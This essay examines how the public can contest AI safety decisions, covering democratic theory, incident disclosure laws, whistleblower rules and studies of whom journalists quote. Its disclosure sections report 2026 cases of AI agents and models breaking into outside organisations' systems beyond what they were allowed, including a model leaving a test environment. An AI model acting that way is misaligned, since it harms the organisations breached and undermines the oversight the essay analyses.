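# How public debate about AI risk is structured, and who takes part in it

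## What it takes for the public to contest a decision about AI safety

People argue in newspapers, parliaments, meetings and online about what harm AI systems could do and who should decide how much of it to accept. Much of this debate is about decisions such as whether a company should release a new model. For example, a company's own staff may have designed the tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, then run them and written up the results. One result looked bad, so the engineers added a safeguard, and the executives now consider the remaining risk acceptable.

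People outside the company will bear part of that risk. To object, they would have to know that a release was coming and what the tests had found. They would also need enough background to tell an alarming result from a harmless one, some allies, a place to take the objection, and someone there with a reason to reply. Their votes are of little direct use, because voters do not choose the company's board.

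### Who takes the decisions now

An AI safety decision is any choice by a company or government about how to test, limit, disclose or accept the risks of an AI system, including whether to train, pause or release it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), make most of these decisions themselves. They choose which dangers to test for, how bad a result must be to delay a release, who gets access to the model and how much to publish. Typically, a safety team runs the tests and advises, executives decide, and a board can in principle overrule or dismiss the executives.

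Legislatures decide what legal duties, if any, developers have, and regulators enforce them. Government agencies also make their own safety decisions when they buy or build AI systems. International bodies let governments agree on principles and share scientific advice, but the power to block a release stays with states and, in Europe, with European Union institutions. Pressure that works on one of these bodies may not work on another. Voters can remove a legislator and a court can overturn a regulator's ruling, but the public has neither remedy when a company's decision breaks no law.

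### The public sphere, and who gets heard in it

People need somewhere to form an objection before they can press it, and political theorists call that place the public sphere. Jürgen Habermas's *The Public Sphere* (1974), an encyclopedia article first published in German in 1964, defines it as the part of social life in which something like public opinion can form. Part of it forms whenever private people meet and talk freely about matters of general interest. In a large society, this discussion has to take place through the press and broadcasters. The state is outside the public sphere, and citizens within the sphere criticise it.

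Habermas dated the idea to the eighteenth century, when people had to fight for public information against monarchies that governed in secret. On his account, the public gains a lasting influence over government only where those in power have to make information accessible. But he was writing about states, and frontier AI developers are companies, which can treat a test result as a trade secret even if it might be a public record in a ministry.

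Nancy Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, argued that democratic theory needs the idea of a public sphere, but criticized the version Habermas had described, in which people set aside rank and wealth and argue as if they were equals. Fraser objected that they remain unequal, and that pretending otherwise usually helps those who already have an advantage. Law and property rules at first kept women and working men out of public debate. After those rules were gone, manners still partly excluded them, because the accepted style of speaking marked who belonged. Fraser pointed to research on mixed-sex meetings. Although no rule excluded anyone, men interrupted more and spoke for longer, and women's remarks more often went unanswered.

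Letting more people into the general debate would not fix this, so Fraser argued that people who fare badly in it also need places of their own to work out what they want before they argue for it in front of everyone else. She called these subaltern counterpublics. Her main example was the American feminist movement, whose journals, bookshops and research centres spread terms such as "sexual harassment" and turned domestic violence from a private matter into a public one. She acknowledged that some counterpublics are anti-democratic and that some exclude people themselves.

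Fraser also described how a subject can drop out of public debate. Somebody labels it a matter of private ownership, market necessity, or "technical problems for managers and planners", and the discussion moves to specialised settings where few people can follow it. Her example was workplace democracy, but all three labels also fit the release decision described above, because the company owns the model, its rivals may be about to release theirs, and only specialists can understand the tests.

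She also distinguishes weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong publics, such as parliaments, whose debates end in binding decisions. Most argument about AI safety takes place in weak publics.

Theorists of deliberative democracy now generally accept Fraser's emphasis on inequality in debate and her view that there are several competing publics, according to *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017). According to *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, Habermas maintained that the early public sphere excluded people but left room for self-criticism, and so could become more inclusive. He also conceded that his account of its later decline may have been too harsh.

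### Contestability and legitimacy

A decision process is contestable when outsiders can challenge it and it responds to their challenges. Public debate alone doesn't guarantee this, because even a lively debate can leave a decision unchanged. The idea of contestability has two main sources in political theory.

In *Polyarchy*, Robert Dahl (1971) argued that a government stays responsive to its citizens over time only if they can form preferences, make them known to each other and to the government, and have them weighed equally. He listed eight institutional guarantees for this, including the freedom to form organisations and access to alternative sources of information. He observed that countries provide these guarantees to different degrees, varying in how much opposition they allow (public contestation) and in how large a share of the people may take part (inclusiveness). Britain at the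 end of the eighteenth century had vigorous opposition but a very small electorate, while the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no contestation.

Dahl was comparing national regimes, so his ideas apply only loosely to companies. Still, a developer's survey of many thousands of users may, like the Soviet case, be very inclusive while allowing no opposition.

The other source is the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004), who held in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that democracy has a contestatory side as well as an electoral one. Pettit observed that few people would call a country democratic if its courts were not independent, even if its elections were clean. Between elections, citizens can go to courts or ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints) to challenge particular decisions that they think fail to serve the public interest. In a later lecture,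 Pettit (2024) described such a system as polycentric, meaning that it has many centres of power and many channels for controlling them. The public has to rely on contestation more than usual for AI, because elections affect a developer's board only through the laws that the winners pass.

Whether the public can contest a decision affects its legitimacy, meaning whether people have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Approval in polls doesn't establish legitimacy, since people may like a decision that nobody had the right to make. Writing on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them well. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure in between is open, accountable and fair.

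A decision can be legitimate on one of these grounds but not another. A developer with a spotless record could claim legitimacy by results for a string of releases that no outsider ever examined. But results are known only after a release, and if the danger is a catastrophe, the evidence against the decision comes too late to use. Contestability strengthens the procedure and gives the public a say while the decision can still change. Whether good experts could make up for a lack of contestability is a separate dispute.

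### Why consultation is not enough

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor, legal scholars in Brisbane, apply these ideas to private companies. They begin by pointing out that nobody agrees on what "the public interest" requires, though AI companies and governments both like the phrase. Somebody therefore has to decide what it requires, and companies have tried two ways of involving the public in that decision.

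One approach is to count preferences, by polling users or by testing which chatbot answers they like better. This identifies the majority view, but the majority can easily overlook a threat that falls mostly on a minority, even when everybody shares the interest at stake, such as freedom from harassment. Voting schemes that let people register how strongly they feel do not solve this problem, because a majority can feel strongly too.

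The other way is deliberation, in which a group studies a question, exchanges reasons and looks for agreement. Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies, and Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude. Such exercises often use a mini-public, a small group of ordinary people usually drawn by lot to resemble the population.

Cohen and Suzor describe several ways such a process can exclude people. The public affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as users find new things to do with it, so participants end up guessing at the situation of people who are absent. The company also sets the agenda and keeps the right to judge which recommendations are feasible. In interview research that Cohen and Suzor cite, AI practitioners described quick consultations on narrow questions, seldom on what problem to work on. The company in the opening example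 could convene an excellent panel on how its model should discuss politics without ever opening the release itself to discussion. Finally, a process that aims at consensus can hide who the consensus left out.

Cohen and Suzor want to keep deliberation and add a way for people the company did not invite to object to things it did not ask about. The prospect of such a challenge also gives executives a reason to respond, which a consultation they control may not.

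### What contestation requires

They propose three requirements as a starting point rather than a complete list: the capability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent information.

One reason to organise is that a single objector rarely has the time, money or technical knowledge to challenge a developer. A group can pool these, and its members learn how to take part by doing it. But most formal routes are designed for individuals. A user can appeal against the removal of a post, and in some jurisdictions a person can demand that a human review an automated decision. Claimants in a group lawsuit need a recognised legal ground and proof of who caused the harm, and low expected damages deter lawyers. Some courts also require a concrete injury, which is a particular problem for AI safety because an objection may be intended to prevent an injury before it happens.

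Companies run advisory councils and meet campaigners, but Cohen and Suzor found the record mixed: much of the contact is informal, outsiders often need a personal connection or a public scandal to get a response, and companies listen more to groups that represent major sources of revenue. Cohen and Suzor propose opening these channels to groups that meet objective criteria, so that access doesn't depend on an invitation, and letting public-interest groups negotiate rules directly with developers. They would also let members of standards bodies publish dissenting opinions.

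Above all, they want several channels for contesting decisions, because pressure through one can add to pressure through another. Their best example is the Australian government's "robodebt" scheme, an automated system for reclaiming welfare payments. Its errors and illegality came to light through individual complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, social media campaigns, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. But most of the official bodies involved had powers over a government department that they would not automatically have over an AI company.

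Separation of powers usually refers to legislatures, executives and courts. Cohen and Suzor give two reasons to want something like it inside and around companies. It prevents one person or body from acting unchecked. It also divides a decision into stages run by different people, so they have to give one another reasons and their disagreements come into the open.

Cohen and Suzor use OpenAI as a cautionary case. In late 2023 the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign, investors pressed for his return, and he came back while most of the board left. The board had formal authority over the business and was meant to protect a public mission, but employees and financial partners, most visibly Microsoft, could make it give way. Cohen and Suzor also fault the design of this arrangement, because a body that can simply remove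 another has no formal incentive to explain itself. The board gave no clear and specific reasons at the time, so the dismissal looked arbitrary from outside.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is limited evidence about AI safety decisions, because it was not clearly a dispute over a test or a release. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal, gave a breakdown in trust as the main reason for it. The episode is better evidence about leverage, since the people who reversed the decision could withdraw their labour or their money, and the general public could do neither.

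Cohen and Suzor favour many semi-independent guardians who check each other over a single guardian with a veto. They borrow an example from the drug industry, where a production manager needs the chief executive's approval to overrule an adverse quality-control finding. In AI, the guardians could include red teams (people who attack a model to find its faults), auditors, ethics boards, and government customers who write safety terms into their contracts. These guardians need protection from dismissal and from conflicts of interest. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees challenged some of the appointments. Members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned en masse when the company failed to consult them about taser-equipped drones for schools.

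Finally, the public needs information that does not come only from the decision-maker. Without it, nobody can tell which decisions deserve a challenge, so allies and channels are of little use. Even honest disclosure can influence what people scrutinize. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the contents of social media platforms' political advertising archives influenced which stories journalists pursued at election time.

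They accept that some self-reporting is unavoidable, as it is in aviation and nuclear power, and look for ways to check it. Auditors could rotate, publish their findings, and sell the audited company no other services. Members of the public could report incidents to an open database, which would help people with the same complaint find each other. A right of access modelled on freedom-of-information law could fill some of the gaps. European law already gives researchers a conditional right to data from large online platforms.

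The requirements depend on one another. Auditors supply facts that campaigners can use, and campaigners make it harder for a company to get rid of its auditors. Cohen and Suzor argue persuasively from democratic theory and from cases, many of which concern social media rules and gig work, but they do not measure whether companies that meet the requirements make better decisions. They call for experiments to find out. Separating powers also slows decisions down, a drawback they mention only briefly. The delay is welcome when a company is rushing a release, but less so when it urgently needs to recall a product.

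### From hearing of a decision to getting an answer

The obstacles for an objector are, in rough order, learning of the decision, noticing it among other issues, understanding it, finding a channel for objecting, and getting an answer. This order is a way to organize the explanation, not an established theory, and real campaigns do not keep to it. In the robodebt affair, for example, lawsuits and inquiries brought out facts that the objectors could have used at the start.

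What she can learn depends on what companies and governments disclose, and whether she notices depends largely on the news. Agenda-setting is the influence of media and political actors on which issues people think about, as distinct from what they think of them. A month of headlines about AI can get people thinking about the subject without changing their opinions on it. Issue salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others. Someone may favour strict testing of AI models and still vote on the cost of housing.

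Indexing, a term from the political scientist Lance Bennett, is the tendency of journalists to report only views within the range that officials and other powerful sources express. If ministers and executives agree that a model is safe, a critic may have trouble getting into the story.

Framing an issue, which means presenting it so that one aspect defines it, affects how people understand it. News coverage can present a new data centre as a step towards human extinction, a threat to jobs or the cause of higher electricity bills, and the choice affects which remedies seem relevant and who seems qualified to speak. Technical vocabulary and the language of the debate also affect understanding.

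The channels through which the public can contest a decision about AI safety include elections, hearings, consultations, courts and protests. People often reach these channels through civil society, meaning organised groups such as charities, unions and churches that are neither government nor business. Uptake is the decision-maker's response, which may be to adopt the objection, answer it or ignore it. According to *Democracy what why how* (2025), a lecture handout on democratic control, those who make and apply laws should explain their reasons in public terms. That rule does not cover a company's decision to release a model unless a statute extends it to such decisions.

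## What the public is told, and when

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model's dangers comes from the company that built it. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some also publish risk reports, which cover the danger from their models more generally. The company decides which tests to run, what the documents say and when to publish them.

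A system card also can't include what the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs in July and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. Nobody at Anthropic had known about the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

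### Who else can inform the public

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and writes up its own results. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. Developers agree to give the institute access before a release, but no British law requires them to, so the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it reports on. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for dangers to national security, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Officials see the results of such vetting first and decide how much to tell the public.

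Developers also bring in independent evaluators and often set the scope of the evaluation, though they may not control its findings. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published 37 pages of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that covers the attack but ends before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible and decided what to say.

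The victim of an intrusion can publish its own account, but only if it notices the intrusion. Hugging Face published a detailed account in late July, when OpenAI had offered only a few short updates. Forlini (2026) drew this contrast in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. None of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. In the worst of those incidents, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live company data. If any of those rows concern customers, those customers could not find out from anything Anthropic published.

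Companies don't control when press inquiries and leaks make information public, though inquiries depend on newsrooms that can afford reporters who understand the subject. Leaks are also haphazard. According to Shazhaev's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026), a misconfigured publishing system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to anyone in March 2026. An accident like that exposes files regardless of their importance.

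Courts and parliaments can demand documents and testimony, so a judge or committee has some say over what is disclosed, but the process is slow. Some of the reasons for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 came out about two years later, when Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for it, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.

### Four incidents and their dates

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI identified an attack inside its own network on 19 July, and that on 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about it and realised the two companies were investigating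 the same incident. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, about ten days after the attack according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Much was still undisclosed on 24 July, when Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. The full technical report came out a month later.

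Google, by contrast, made nothing public about a security incident involving its Gemini model until The Wall Street Journal sent questions, according to the Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for several developers, had told Google in late July that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during a test in May. The Tribune reported that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities. Google confirmed the Journal's story on Friday 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

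The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reported Google's position that the incident did not require public disclosure. Google argued that the model did no damage and stopped each time it identified a target as real. It likened the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites outsiders to test its systems, and Google gave no indication that these three companies had done so.

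In the fourth case, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The table gives the dates for this case in Australian time. Where only the month of an event is known, the table shows the delay as a range.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer knew | Authorities heard | Public heard | Event to public | Developer's knowledge to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
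| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 5 days; 10 days | 1 day |
| Claude in security tests | From April, day unknown | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Gemini in a security test | May, day unknown | Late July | Yes, date unknown | 18 September | 110–140 days | At least 49 days |
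| OpenAI agent at Medicare | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days | At least 43 days |

Most of Anthropic's delay came from not knowing, and it published quickly once it knew. Google, and OpenAI in the Medicare case, each kept the information from the public for at least six weeks, though the Australian government also had it for part of that time.

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have caught its intruder, and its case is the only one that the public heard about within a week. The other three came to light afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, Irregular alerted Google after the same news, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the review that followed. The public may therefore have learned much of what it did that year because Hugging Face caught its intruder. Four cases are too few to establish a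 rule, and the table includes only incidents that have been disclosed.

### From a public inbox to a parliamentary hearing

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, puts the messages in order.

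OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and it got into the portal and retrieved non-public data. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and spent several days confirming the problem. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. In the messages, government staff worry that OpenAI might announce the breach before they are ready to.

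Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the hack himself at a press conference in New York during the United Nations General Assembly, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*. He was there to argue for international control of AI. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* describes the opposition's deputy leader as reticent when reporters asked about the coincidence. These accounts don't prove that Albanese chose the date for effect, but he could have. Once OpenAI had informed the government, ministers shared control of when the public was told and could also set the tone. The deputy prime minister told Australians that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient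 records.

On 6 October, less than two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and began by apologizing. Altman had declined to come, as The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed speaking to the affected organisations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

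In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the company had not gone straight to ministers because staff saw the situation as technical and looked for technical counterparts. He said this was not good enough. The company had changed its practice, and the previous week it had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours.

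At the hearing, therefore, an executive whom Australian voters cannot elect or dismiss gave reasons and made a commitment. The public could not check his answers against the government's papers, which came out seven weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also gave evidence, said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report a breach, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

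Albanese announced on 10 November that a bill he plans to introduce in 2027 would make AI incident reporting mandatory and create a new regulator. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the government's review, which led to the proposal, as advising it only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The government released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. It is also considering making developers publish their safety frameworks and notify the Australian government of incidents. The public could then read the frameworks, but might still have to rely on ministers to tell them about incidents.

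### What developers must disclose by law

In September, Fortune (2026) stated that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. That claim needs qualifying for California, where SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require an outside audit.

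Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public doesn't see these reports, which are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office is to publish an anonymised summary each year. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally.

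The definition of an incident is narrow. Most of it covers only death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has begun to do harm. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack fits the definition, and the Medicare breach probably doesn't fit it.

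New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports, so here too the public will get a summary after the event.

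Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Specific deadlines come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also give the AI Office a full report on each model, but need to publish a summary only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

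The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a September incident in which agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. Nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI could therefore tell whether OpenAI had met the reporting deadline.

Under all these laws, the reporting period begins when the developer learns of an incident. With a 15-day limit running from 12 August, officials would have heard about the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The limit would not have shortened the months when the test records of the Claude and Gemini intrusions went unread. The National (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responding to the Hugging Face attack with a call for regular, mandatory and independent safety testing as well as mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

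### What insiders can say

Employees may know about a problem long before the public does, and contracts can keep them quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

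California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report risks. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and the developer may not punish them for it or forbid it by contract. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These provisions do not cover an engineer outside that group, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper.

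European law gives whistleblowers more protection when they go public. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects people who disclose a breach publicly if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger to the public is imminent.

Staff can also resign and say why. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions that Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion after a researcher resigned, citing safety concerns. The order of events doesn't show that the resignation prompted Anthropic's report.

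### The argument over secrecy

Developers have some good reasons for withholding information. A full account of a breach can teach other people to repeat it, especially while the same flaw remains open elsewhere. After its models exploited a software flaw, OpenAI reported it to the software's maker so that it could be repaired. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations concerned, and promised to release one with light redactions. The problem is worse for tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because an alarming result may itself be dangerous information. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, since rivals could learn from a detailed description of how a model works.

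Nearly all of this supports withholding the method, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident happened. Security researchers already separate the two. Google's own Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025, it has also announced within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so, and which product is affected. By that standard, Google could have said in early August that Gemini had broken into three companies, without naming them or explaining how.

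If the details are too dangerous to publish even after a delay, an independent reviewer can still read them. In July Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts. In the Hugging Face review, the company under examination chose the dates, which shows how this approach can go wrong. A regulator could set the scope instead. It would also help to rotate auditors and have them publish their findings, as Cohen and Suzor propose.

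Published summaries are the weakest remedy because the company decides what belongs in them. SB 53 partly fixes this by letting readers know when something has been removed. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

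Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the July attack to argue that no company working in secret will solve AI safety. He would probably think so anyway, since his business is built on sharing models openly. Kwon's concession in Sydney is more telling because it went against his own company's earlier conduct. He told the committee that OpenAI had made a mistake by waiting for complete facts.

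A harder objection is that disclosure laws could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found its three incidents, by voluntarily searching old records. If each discovery brings fines and headlines, the next company may prefer not to search. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, which would reduce that risk. But those protections would not give an uninterested company a reason to search, so the law would need to require searching as well as reporting. California partly does this by requiring large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

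## Whom journalists quote about AI

Most people learn about a system card or a 91-page incident review from the news rather than by reading it, and a reporter chooses who explains it to them. Since 2018, researchers in several countries have counted whom reporters quote about AI. In their counts, reporters usually quote people from companies most and people from civil society hardly at all.

### How an AI story gets made

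A news story needs a peg, meaning a reason to publish it today. Companies can create one whenever they like by launching a product, announcing an investment or holding a conference. A critic who thinks developers test their models badly may be right for years without any event that gives journalists a peg.

Reporters often learn of the event from a press release. In interviews for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, one British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some interviewees strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. The practice can lead different outlets to publish the same quotation. In *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged*, Tuasikal and Gunawan (2024) found that two Indonesian news sites had run the same quotation about the Microsoft technology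 in a bank's chatbot under different headlines.

Generalists now do more of the reporting on science and technology, and they depend more than specialist reporters on what institutions tell them. A specialist may know whether a test result is alarming, but even specialists depend on institutions to some extent when they cover frontier AI, because the people who know a new model best work for the company that built it. The company also decides who can try the model before release and which reporters get an interview.

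The reporter then needs quotations, usually within hours. The company has an executive and a press officer ready. The reporter has to find an independent academic, who may be teaching or may say nothing usable, so reporters go back to people who have given them usable quotations before. One of the British journalists admitted that "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Some reporters also reuse quotations from other outlets' articles, so one appearance in the news tends to lead to several more. Reporters at tabloids and online-only outlets also described traffic targets, which push them towards topics and names that readers already click on.

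Editors may leave the company involved out of a headline. "AI will cause mass job loss", for example, presents the technology as the actor. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans who drive the harm. A reader who sees only the headline may not realise that someone made a decision that could be contested.

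A fair reporter asks the company for comment even when a story starts with a leak or a press inquiry, so the company's explanation usually appears in the first story. That is why Google's comparison with a bug bounty circulated alongside the news of Gemini's break-ins.

Stuart Hall and colleagues described a similar process in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a book about how British newspapers covered mugging. They argued that deadlines and the duty to be impartial lead reporters to rely on accredited spokespeople, such as police chiefs and judges. These spokespeople become the "primary definers" of the issue, because they are the first to say what the problem is, and anyone who disagrees has to start from their version. For example, in a story about how much better a new AI model is at programming, a critic who asks whether the company should have released it at all may seem off topic.

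Hall's account differs from indexing, under which the range of views in the news widens as soon as the powerful disagree. The sociologist Philip Schlesinger made a related objection to Hall, that official sources compete and a primary definer can lose its position. This matters for AI because the spokespeople are rival companies and governments rather than a single police force.

### What the counts found

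*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were pegged to a company's product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources and universities about 17%. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one, and most of those from industry were chief executives or other senior managers. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

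Few articles about AI cited anyone from civil society. *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) puts the share at 4% for the British press and, citing Fischer and Puschmann (2021), gives the same figure for the German press.

In the United States, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Of all the people mentioned, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% in civil society. The newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One article named its industry experts but attributed warnings about job losses and disinformation to unnamed "civil society groups and academics". The percentages deserve less weight than the British ones because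 they cover a single newspaper over three months and Barakat doesn't say how many articles the sample contained.

In the most detailed study, Tuasikal and Gunawan read 777 articles that five Indonesian news sites published between January and June 2024, and sorted the 1,025 sources by hand. Business supplied 55.6% of the sources, government 16.4%, universities 13%, members of the public 10.7% and advocacy groups 4.2%. Liputan6 raised the business share because it published 309 of the articles and drew 67% of its sources from business. At Detik and Kompas, the next largest sites, the share was about 49%.

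Even the Indonesian figures overstate how often journalists quoted academics and campaigners, because many of these people appeared in opinion pieces instead of news reports. Kompas ran 18 such pieces, and one law professor wrote 11 of them. Members of the campaign group ICT Watch wrote 5 of the 11 at Detik. One of them, Donny Utoyo, told the researchers that he had a direct connection to Detik's deputy editor. He thought grassroots groups without such a connection lack the resources to be heard.

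*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, from the media monitoring company Carma, summarises an analysis of 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage, Elon Musk 27% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4%. The summary doesn't explain how Carma's staff classified the articles, so the figures are best treated as rough.

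| Study | Coverage examined | Industry's share | Civil society's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | 33% of sources | 4% of articles |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | 67% of people quoted | 3.5% of people mentioned |
| Tuasikal and Gunawan | Five Indonesian sites, January–June 2024 | 55.6% of sources | 4.2% of sources |
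| Carma | 500 outlets in 37 markets, 2025 | Chief executives 43% of leading commentator groups | Not reported |

The researchers counted different things, so the table can't show whether industry's share has grown. Still, it is striking that civil society's share is near 4% in London, New York and Jakarta. All of these counts end before 2026, when many of the largest AI stories were about break-ins rather than launches.

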